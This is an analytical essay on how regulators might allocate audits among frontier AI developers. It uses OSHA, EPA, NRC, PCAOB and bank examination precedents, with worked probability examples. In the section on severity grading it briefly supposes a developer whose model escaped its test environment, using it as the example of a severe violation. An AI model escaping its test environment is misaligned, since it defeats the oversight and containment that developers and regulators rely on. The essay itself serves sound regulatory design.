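From 1986, OSHA fully inspected every tenth worksite, whatever its log showed. These inspections let auditors see what the logs left out. GAO's *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988) reviewed 148 of them. Employers at 26 of the sites had no log. The table covers the other 122.

| Injury rate in the log | Worksites | At least one serious violation | Five or more |
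|---|---|---|---|
| Average or above | 72 | 76% | 25% |
| Below average | 50 | 60% | 16% |

Under the old procedure, all 50 sites in the bottom row would have avoided a physical inspection. Their logs contained some information, but not enough to justify skipping the inspections. False logs are only part of the reason, since a dangerous workplace can have few injuries in a given year by chance. The evidence of evasion is clearer for nine employers that OSHA cited for significant record-keeping violations. All nine had earlier avoided a physical inspection because their logs showed few injuries, and one of them, later fined $690,000, had done so twice.

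Under-reporting also happens without any intent to deceive inspectors. Employers misunderstand the rules, and workers may hide injuries because they fear losing their jobs, according to ISHN's *Many injury/illness records are not reliable, according to government study*. When OSHA looked for errors by checking logs against medical records, compensation claims and interviews, an inspection took about 40 hours instead of the usual 10.

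OSHA now treats unusually low injury rates as a reason for suspicion. *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (OSHA, 2025) says the agency may select workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are high, if their rates are far below their industry's average, or if they failed to file. OSHA picks the low-rate workplaces and those that failed to file at random, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance*.

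An AI regulator could copy this by auditing developers that report very few incidents, but it would only work where incidents are common. If honest developers report an average of four incidents a year and the number follows a Poisson distribution, only about 2% will report none in a given year. If the average is one a year, about 37% will report none, so reporting none is hardly suspicious.

### Lowering the count without hiding anything

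A developer can also move activity to where auditors don't count violations. If the rule covers only released models, the developer can keep a risky model for internal use. If the rule divides violations by the number of models, the developer can lower its rate by releasing more minor variants. A developer with 12 violations and 12 models would halve its rate by releasing 12 more models without any new violations.

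Under California's SB 53, large developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. A developer can therefore also lower its violation count by replacing a precise promise with a vague one, although its models may be no safer. Ranking developers by broken promises would reward this unless the regulator also set minimum contents for the frameworks.

Companies can contest how auditors classify their findings, too. Some of the EPA's criteria for high priority violators are clear, such as failing to obtain a required permit, but others depend on whether a testing or reporting failure was "substantial". The more a classification costs a company, the more it is worth paying lawyers to change it. A company with more lawyers could therefore have a shorter record than another company that behaved the same way.

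Regulators can themselves distort the count by bargaining. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes, as an alternative to Harrington's explanation, that an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might overlook a late document if the developer improves its risk assessment. This could be good for safety, but the late document would be missing from the record when an analyst later fits a model to it.

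### What disclosure costs a developer

Such a rule could especially discourage developers from voluntarily disclosing incidents. A company that discloses an incident can attract investigations that less open competitors avoid, as happened with OpenAI and Anthropic this year. If the findings then move it up the ranking used to choose audits, its disclosure also makes it more likely to be audited.

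Suppose a developer finds its own violation. The fine is 100, a recorded violation brings extra audits that cost the developer 40, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the violation if the developer hides it. The table compares the costs of disclosing and hiding under different rules.

| How the regulator treats disclosure | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine, and the violation counts in the ranking | 140 | 28 |
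| Fine cut by 80%, but the violation still counts | 60 | 28 |
| Fine cut by 80%, and the violation does not count | 20 | 28 |
| Fine cut by 80%, the violation counts, and hiding it adds a penalty of 200 | 60 | 68 |

In this example, a large discount on the fine is not enough to get the developer to disclose a violation, because the extra audits alone cost it more than hiding the violation does. The regulator must also leave disclosed violations out of the ranking, punish concealment, or make discovery more likely.

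If the count leaves out violations that developers disclose, the ranking ignores violations that did happen. A developer that disclosed ten violations would rank below one with a single violation that auditors found. The regulator could record disclosed violations separately and use them to decide what to check at every developer, so that no developer would bring an extra audit on itself by disclosing one.

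Aviation goes further in protecting people who report. American pilots can send reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection excludes crimes and accidents. Removing names works for pilots because there are thousands of them, but with six frontier developers, the description of an incident could easily reveal the company. If the reports did stay anonymous, they couldn't be used to rank developers.

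Mandatory incident reporting makes it illegal to stay silent and adds a penalty for concealment, as in the last row of the table. The developer still has to notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition. Whistleblowers can raise the chance that a regulator learns of a hidden violation. If disclosure earns an 80% discount but the violation still counts toward the developer's record, disclosing is better for the developer once that chance exceeds 43%.

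Current AI laws contain the mandatory parts of this package and little of the rest.

| Measure | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty for self-reported violations | Not among the factors that Article 101 lists for setting fines | No specific discount; the penalty depends on severity |
| Promise not to use reports for enforcement | No | No, though incident reports are exempt from public records requests |
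| Mandatory incident reports | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for all frontier developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under the EU's general whistleblower rules | Yes, mainly for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

The EU treats other AI systems differently. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, national authorities setting fines for providers and users of those systems must consider whether the company reported the violation itself.

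New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies for California's whistleblower protections and weakened the safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a violation might not be covered. The state's rules may soon change, since *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

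### Whether to publish the rule

A secret rule can't deter much, because companies have to know that violations lead to more audits and that clean audits lead to fewer future ones. Publishing the rule also lets a developer check its own record and dispute mistakes. A regulator would struggle to keep the rule secret, because there are so few developers that each would notice who was audited and could guess why.

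One argument for keeping the rule secret is that publishing it shows companies what to manipulate. OSHA's old procedure made manipulation easy because employers controlled the number that inspectors checked, and inspectors would leave if it fell below a sharp cutoff. The remedy was to make some inspections independent of the log, which OSHA could announce without showing employers how to avoid them. An AI regulator could likewise publish what counts, how long it counts and what earns relief, then choose some audits at random and keep secret their dates and the particular records it will check.

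It could also use records that developers have less reason to manage with audits in mind. Finkel (2013), in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, compared OSHA's findings with those of the EPA. Workplace hazards were on average more than five times as severe at sites that often broke environmental rules as at sites the EPA had never inspected. Some of the gap may exist because the two groups contained different kinds of workplaces. For AI developers, comparable records might include findings on privacy or consumer protection, though a company would start to manage those too once it knew they affected its audits.

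Publishing the ranking is a separate decision. The EPA kept an internal watch list of high priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations. Journalists obtained the list through freedom-of-information requests and published it. According to Blundell and colleagues, the resulting attention from local politicians and campaigners appears to have made being on the list worse for companies. This helps deter violations, but it also punishes companies for a classification that may be wrong. AI developers' violation rates are so uncertain that two companies may be effectively tied, and a published ranking would give a false impression of precision. The regulator could publish the rule and each established violation without publishing the ranking.

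### Small penalties and large revenues

Leverage multiplies the deterrent effect of fines, so it still depends on their size. In the example of the two groups, a firm in the strict group complies as long as compliance costs no more than about 352 per period, a little over twice the expected fine of 150. If the regulator cut all fines to a tenth of their size, the limit would fall to about 35. The regulator could raise the limit by inspecting the lenient group less often, which makes that group more attractive, but the firms in that group are the ones that violate.

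SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a day's revenue even for a developer at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose that complying with a rule would delay a product by a month and cost such a developer a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $4.2 million. The developer would save money by violating the rule and paying the maximum penalty, even if it were certain to be caught and leverage doubled the penalty's effect. California also has no audits, so it can't threaten to move developers into a strict group.

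The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, so it grows with the company. A developer with €500 million in turnover would risk a fine of up to €15 million. If complying cost €4.2 million, a 50% chance of that fine would be enough to deter the developer without any leverage. But this depends on developers believing that the Commission would impose the fine, and no provider has yet received one under these rules.

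The regulator could also impose burdens other than fines on developers in the strict group. An audit before every release would take time, which may matter more to a developer than money when competitors release new models every few weeks. But the regulator would need the legal power to delay releases and enough auditors to keep staff shortages from holding up products. A threat to withdraw a model from the market is far more serious, so companies may doubt that a regulator would carry it out over a modest violation.

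Leverage also depends on how much a company cares about the future. Scholz argues in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that firms cooperate only if they care enough about later dealings with the regulator to give up short-term gains. In the two-group example, a firm in the strict group stops complying if it weighs next period's costs at less than about 49% of today's. A developer that expects the next year to decide its place in the market could easily fall below that level, especially if the regulator can audit it only once every year or two.

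## Other ways to divide audit capacity among a few developers

US labour inspectors visit about 1% of farm employers a year, so any rule for choosing whom to visit will leave out nearly all of them. A regulator with eight AI developers in scope and capacity for twelve audits a year can audit all of them. It has to decide how often and how deeply to audit each one, and a prediction from past violations is only one possible basis for that decision.

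### Five allocation rules

| Rule | Inputs | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted violations | Several years of comparable audit findings | Developers that keep breaking rules in ways auditors can detect | Violations at developers with few or no past audits | Cheap to run once the data exist, but collecting them takes years |
| Rank by potential harm | Model capabilities, number of users, safeguards | Problems where a failure would do the most damage | Careless developers with less capable models | Regular capability tests and expert judgement |
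| Audit everyone once, then add audits by risk | A list of developers and a measure of risk | Problems at any developer that a basic audit can find | Problems that only a deep audit can find, at developers that seem low-risk | At least one audit per developer, including well-run ones |
| Select at random | A list of developers | Problems at developers that nobody suspects | Problems at developers that the draw passes over | Some audits go to developers with little risk |
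| Audit after an event | Notice of new models, incidents or complaints | New problems soon after they arise | Gradual decline, and anything that nobody reports | Varies from year to year, so the regulator needs spare staff |

In its first year, a regulator could rank developers by expected harm, which requires no record of violations. A developer's expected harm is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If developer M has a 2% chance of a failure that would do 1,000 units of damage, its expected harm is 20 units. If developer N has a 20% chance of a failure that would do 50 units, its expected harm is 10 units. M ranks higher, although N is ten times as likely to fail. For real AI developers, both the chance and the damage would be rough estimates. The ranking could also differ from one based on how much harm audits would prevent.

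Audits triggered by events could use up all of a regulator's capacity. At Google DeepMind's recent pace of four models in seven weeks, one developer would trigger about 30 audits a year. The regulator would also have to decide which changes are large enough to trigger an audit, and Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on this. They point out that a developer can alter a system's risks without changing the underlying model, by enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter. Auditing only when a developer releases a new model would miss such changes, as well as models used only internally.

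Random selection provides less biased data about the industry, but with so few audits it covers developers unevenly. If the regulator drew one of the eight developers at random for each of its twelve audits, one or two developers would get no audit in an average year. The regulator could avoid this by auditing each developer once and assigning the other four audits by ranking, random draw or recent events.

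### Twelve audits and one hidden problem

Suppose one of the eight developers has a serious hidden problem, and each audit of that developer has a 50% chance of finding it. The regulator has ranked the developers, and p is the probability that the developer with the problem is in the top four. If the ranking is no better than chance, p is 0.5.

One plan is to audit each of the top four three times. If the problem is there, the chance that all three audits miss it is 0.5³, or 0.125, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.875p. The other plan is to audit all eight once and the top four a second time. It finds the problem with probability 0.75 if it is in the top four and 0.5 if it isn't:

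0.75p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.25p

| Chance that the problem is in the top four (p) | Three audits each for the top four | One audit for all, a second for the top four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 75% |

Concentrating on the top four is better only if p is above 0.8. Both plans audit each of the top four at least twice, so they differ only in the last four audits. A third audit of a top-four developer helps only if the first two missed the problem, while a first audit of a lower-ranked developer has a 50% chance of finding a problem if there is one. To make up for this, the top four as a group must be more than four times as likely as the bottom four to contain the problem.

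Few rankings are that good. Chicago's restaurant model put 69% of the businesses with critical violations in the first half of its schedule. With a p of 0.69, the concentrated plan would succeed 60% of the time and the other plan 67%. If the regulator audited everyone once and chose the other four developers at random, it would succeed 62.5% of the time. Even a ranking as good as Chicago's would therefore add less than five percentage points.

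The example assumes that there is exactly one problem, that it lasts all year, that it is equally easy to find at every developer, and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. It also assumes that every audit costs the same and that the ranking doesn't change developers' behaviour. If the chance of detection is q instead of 0.5, the two plans are equally good when

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)²)

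| Chance that one audit finds the problem (q) | Concentration is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 |

Repeat audits are worth more when a single audit is unlikely to find the problem, and even a fairly weak ranking can then justify concentrating them. But this assumes the audits are independent. If a developer withholds the relevant records, repeating the audit won't help. With q at 0.5, the concentrated plan would then succeed with probability 0.5p and the other plan with probability 0.5, so concentrating audits could never be better.

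A smaller body might manage only four audits a year. Over two years it could audit every developer once, which gives a 50% chance of finding a problem that lasts the full two years. It could instead audit the top four twice, which gives a chance of 0.75p, where p is the chance that the developer with the problem is in the top four. The second option is better if p is above 0.67, which Chicago's model would just achieve. The ranking therefore matters more when capacity is scarce, but a smaller body will also have less data for building it.

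### Paperwork lapses and dangerous failures

A violation count gives a late document the same weight as a dangerous failure. Suppose developer X has filed nine documents late and developer Y has let a model escape from its test environment once. Auditors who choose by count would audit X rather than Y.

The regulator can instead weight each violation by severity and add up the weights. If a minor violation counts as 1, a moderate one as 10 and a severe one as 100, X scores 9 and Y scores 100. But the order can depend heavily on the weights. A third developer with twelve moderate violations scores 120 and ranks above Y, but if a moderate violation counts as 5, that developer scores 60 and ranks below Y.

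The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, grades severity without adding up scores. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes how NRC inspectors give each finding a colour according to how much the problem raises the risk of an accident, from green (very low risk) through white and yellow to red. Between 2001 and 2005, inspectors recorded more than 4,000 findings, of which about 97% were green, 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. A ranking of plants by their number of findings would therefore depend almost entirely on green findings, which NRC regional offices recorded at very different rates.

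The NRC uses the colours to decide how much extra inspection a plant gets. The table simplifies the NRC's rules for this. Plants also report measures such as unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC grades on the same colour scale.

| A plant's results | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Baseline inspections only |
| One white, or two in different areas of safety | Baseline plus a short extra inspection |
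| Two white in one area, any three white, or one yellow | Baseline plus a broader extra inspection |
| Several yellow, one red, or white or yellow results that persist for over a year | Baseline plus the most intensive extra inspection |
| Unacceptable margin of safety | An order to change or stop operations |

Under these rules, no number of green findings has the same effect as one white finding. But the NRC looks for patterns among minor findings. If more than three in a year have similar causes, such as staff not following procedures, and the NRC is concerned about the company's progress in fixing them, it opens a broader issue for the company to address. An AI regulator could likewise treat nine late documents as a possible sign that nobody at the developer is responsible for compliance, without ranking them above an escaped model.

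Assigning the colours would be harder for AI auditors, who don't yet have settled standards. Nuclear inspectors can use models of how equipment failures lead to accidents, and their thresholds reflect the potential effects of radiation on health. AI auditors may be able to agree on three or four broad grades, but not that one failure is exactly ten times as bad as another.

The threshold for recording a problem can also change. In NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed recording green findings, those of very low significance, only where a problem has had an actual impact, such as making safety equipment unavailable. Inspectors would classify a problem that could only threaten future reliability as minor and leave it out of the published findings, though the company would still have to fix it. The commissioners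 adopted a leaner programme in March, and the agency expects fewer green findings, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. An analyst who fitted a count model to data from before and after this change could mistake a drop in findings for an improvement in safety.

### Minimum inspections for nuclear plants, accounting firms and banks

The NRC carries out baseline inspections at every nuclear plant, whatever its record. According to GAO, inspections of all kinds took 411,490 hours in 2005, or about 77 hours a week per plant. Baseline inspections took up 73% of that time, and the rest went to extra inspections of plants with problems and special inspections after events such as a leak. The second plan in the twelve-audit example has a similar split, using two thirds of its audits to cover every developer once.

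Most plants now receive only baseline inspections. NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in the best performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. The agency is also cutting baseline inspections by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year per site. Its staff argued that performance had improved, since the number of events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years. They also said that, with fewer hours, inspectors might miss hidden design problems and might take longer to notice early signs of decline.

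The staff's review contains some evidence on whether occasional deep inspections are better than frequent ones. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under a procedure that checks how plants identify and fix their own problems. Only 12 were white, and none of those came from the large team inspection that each plant received every two years. Resident inspectors and other regional staff were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and annual follow-ups. This suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely entirely on one large audit every year or two. It doesn't show that the teams were less skilled, since inspectors on site every day have more chances to find a problem first.

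Even constant inspection can miss a serious problem. After a pineapple-sized cavity was found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the NRC reviewed how its oversight had missed the corrosion. Four years later, GAO still thought the agency's system could be better at spotting early signs of decline.

Accounting is closer to frontier AI in the number of large firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects accounting firms' audits of company accounts. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, every year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. In practice the annual group has six firms. Because the PCAOB inspects all six, it doesn't need to rank them, but it has to choose which of their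 audits to check. It selects some based on risk and others at random, and the firms can't influence the choice.

An AI regulator could copy this by visiting every developer each year and choosing which models and decisions to examine partly by risk and partly at random. Data from past audits could guide the risk-based part, even though they can't reliably rank the developers. The random part would also help with what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, where auditors examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

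The PCAOB's chair wants inspectors to use the accounting firms' own assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms may know about risks that inspectors would otherwise miss. But the more inspectors rely on these assessments, the more reason firms have to make their clients look safe, just as employers could make their workplaces look safe in OSHA's injury logs.

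US bank regulators also visit every institution, but vary the interval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, must by law conduct a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations* (2025). Between visits, examiners review financial data every quarter and ask managers about changes. In September 2026, regulators raised the size limit for the 18-month interval from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). A bank must also be well managed and well capitalised to qualify.

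For AI developers, a regulator could similarly set the interval between audits by the potential harm of their models and allow longer intervals only for companies with no unresolved serious findings. It would also have to specify what each audit covers. The OCC has kept its legal minimum for smaller banks but dropped several fixed checks, including a flood-insurance compliance test every three examination cycles. Examiners now decide whether to do that test based on risk. This saves time at banks with few loans that require flood insurance, but a full examination may no longer include the same checks at every bank.

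### Staff, frequency and depth

Giving every developer a minimum audit requires enough auditors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine settings, nearly all in the United States, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. To estimate how many staff a public body would need for advanced AI, they scaled the number of public auditing staff in several industries to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion.

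| Industry | Actual public auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of staff if AI remains a risky industry with few large firms. They call the figures rough, and the results are sensitive to the method. If the AI industry doubled, every number in the last column would double, even if the number of developers to audit did not grow. The results also depend on which staff are counted. The study lists fewer than 30 staff for accounting, but the PCAOB had 864 at the end of 2025 and expected to have 817 a year later, according to Thomson Reuters.

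The study also assumes that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, which is easier to apply to a small group of developers. At a dozen auditors per threat, the 38 people on the European AI Office's safety team could examine about three threats at a time, either at one developer or spread across three.

Private auditors could do part of the work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check governance and security and test models through ordinary access, under public oversight. A regulator could also keep a list of accredited outside experts to call on when several new models or incidents arrive at once.

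Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors for most of this work and give rough prices. An audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would last a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. One at the second level would take months and cost $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They suggest deep assessments once or twice a year. Assessing eight developers twice a year would take 16 audits, more than the 12 in the example.

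One round of audits would cost at least $5.2 million to $6.4 million if the four most advanced of the eight developers had second-level audits and the other four had first-level audits. That is about 2% of the $272.9 million for staff in the PCAOB's 2026 budget.

The two proposals are hard to reconcile. The PCAOB's budget is roughly $330,000 per employee. At that rate, $1 million would pay a dozen auditors for three months, which is enough to test for one threat if Stein and colleagues' upper figure is right. But a second-level audit is supposed to cover one or more systems and the company's wider practices. Either such an audit would cost far more than $1 million or most threats would need far fewer than a dozen people. Pilot audits that recorded the hours spent on each task could show which is true.

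A regulator could also do fewer, deeper audits. The money for twelve first-level audits would pay for between three and seven at the second level. According to Brundage and colleagues, first-level auditors can't detect gaps between a company's documents and what it does, while second-level auditors can in the areas they examine. If the hidden problem in the twelve-audit example were such a gap, twelve first-level audits would miss it however the regulator distributed them, but four second-level audits might find it. The regulator could give four developers second-level audits and the other four first-level audits, then swap the groups each year. Every developer would then get a second-level audit every two years, but a problem that began just after one could go unnoticed for most of that time.

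### Cost, security and closeness to the developers

Auditing every developer can spend money on companies with few problems. The NRC made this argument for its cuts, noting that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little, but it had 25 years of data on how plants perform. An AI regulator that cut its minimum audits before collecting such data would rely on an untested belief about which developers are safe.

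Audits can also create security risks. Auditors may need access to model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards, and audit reports may describe ways to misuse the model. Stein and colleagues also warn that test questions could leak into a model's training data, which would spoil later tests. They suggest security clearances for auditors who examine the inner workings of highly capable models.

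Auditing every developer exposes more companies to these risks than auditing only the top of a ranking. It could also make an auditor who works with several developers a more attractive target, since one breach could reveal secrets from all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that audits be split so that no one sees everything. They also want test environments that stop the developer from watching the tests. Researchers have worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try a system that protects both sides, but only on small models not in commercial use.

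A regulator can become too close to the companies it visits, and this is the hardest objection to answer with money or technology. The danger is greater with only a few developers, because the same people meet every year and many qualified auditors have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A rule that repeatedly sends auditors to the top few companies could bring them even closer.

The PCAOB's recent results show how difficult it can be to tell whether this has happened. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, examines the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest accounting firms. That share was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The post puts the probability that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the author suspects that the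 regulator became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The firms can also challenge draft findings before publication. The author calls this explanation speculative because the law keeps most of the process confidential.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for private auditors, including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit. They also want to limit how much an audit firm depends on any one client. Other industries often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only eight developers, for equal fees, would get 12.5% from each, so it would need other clients to meet a 10% limit.

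They also recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the AI auditors, with many board members from outside both industries and support from more than one government. This body could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the first auditor's violation counts fell from year to year but the second auditor's did not, the first auditor's leniency would be a more likely explanation than better conduct by the developer.
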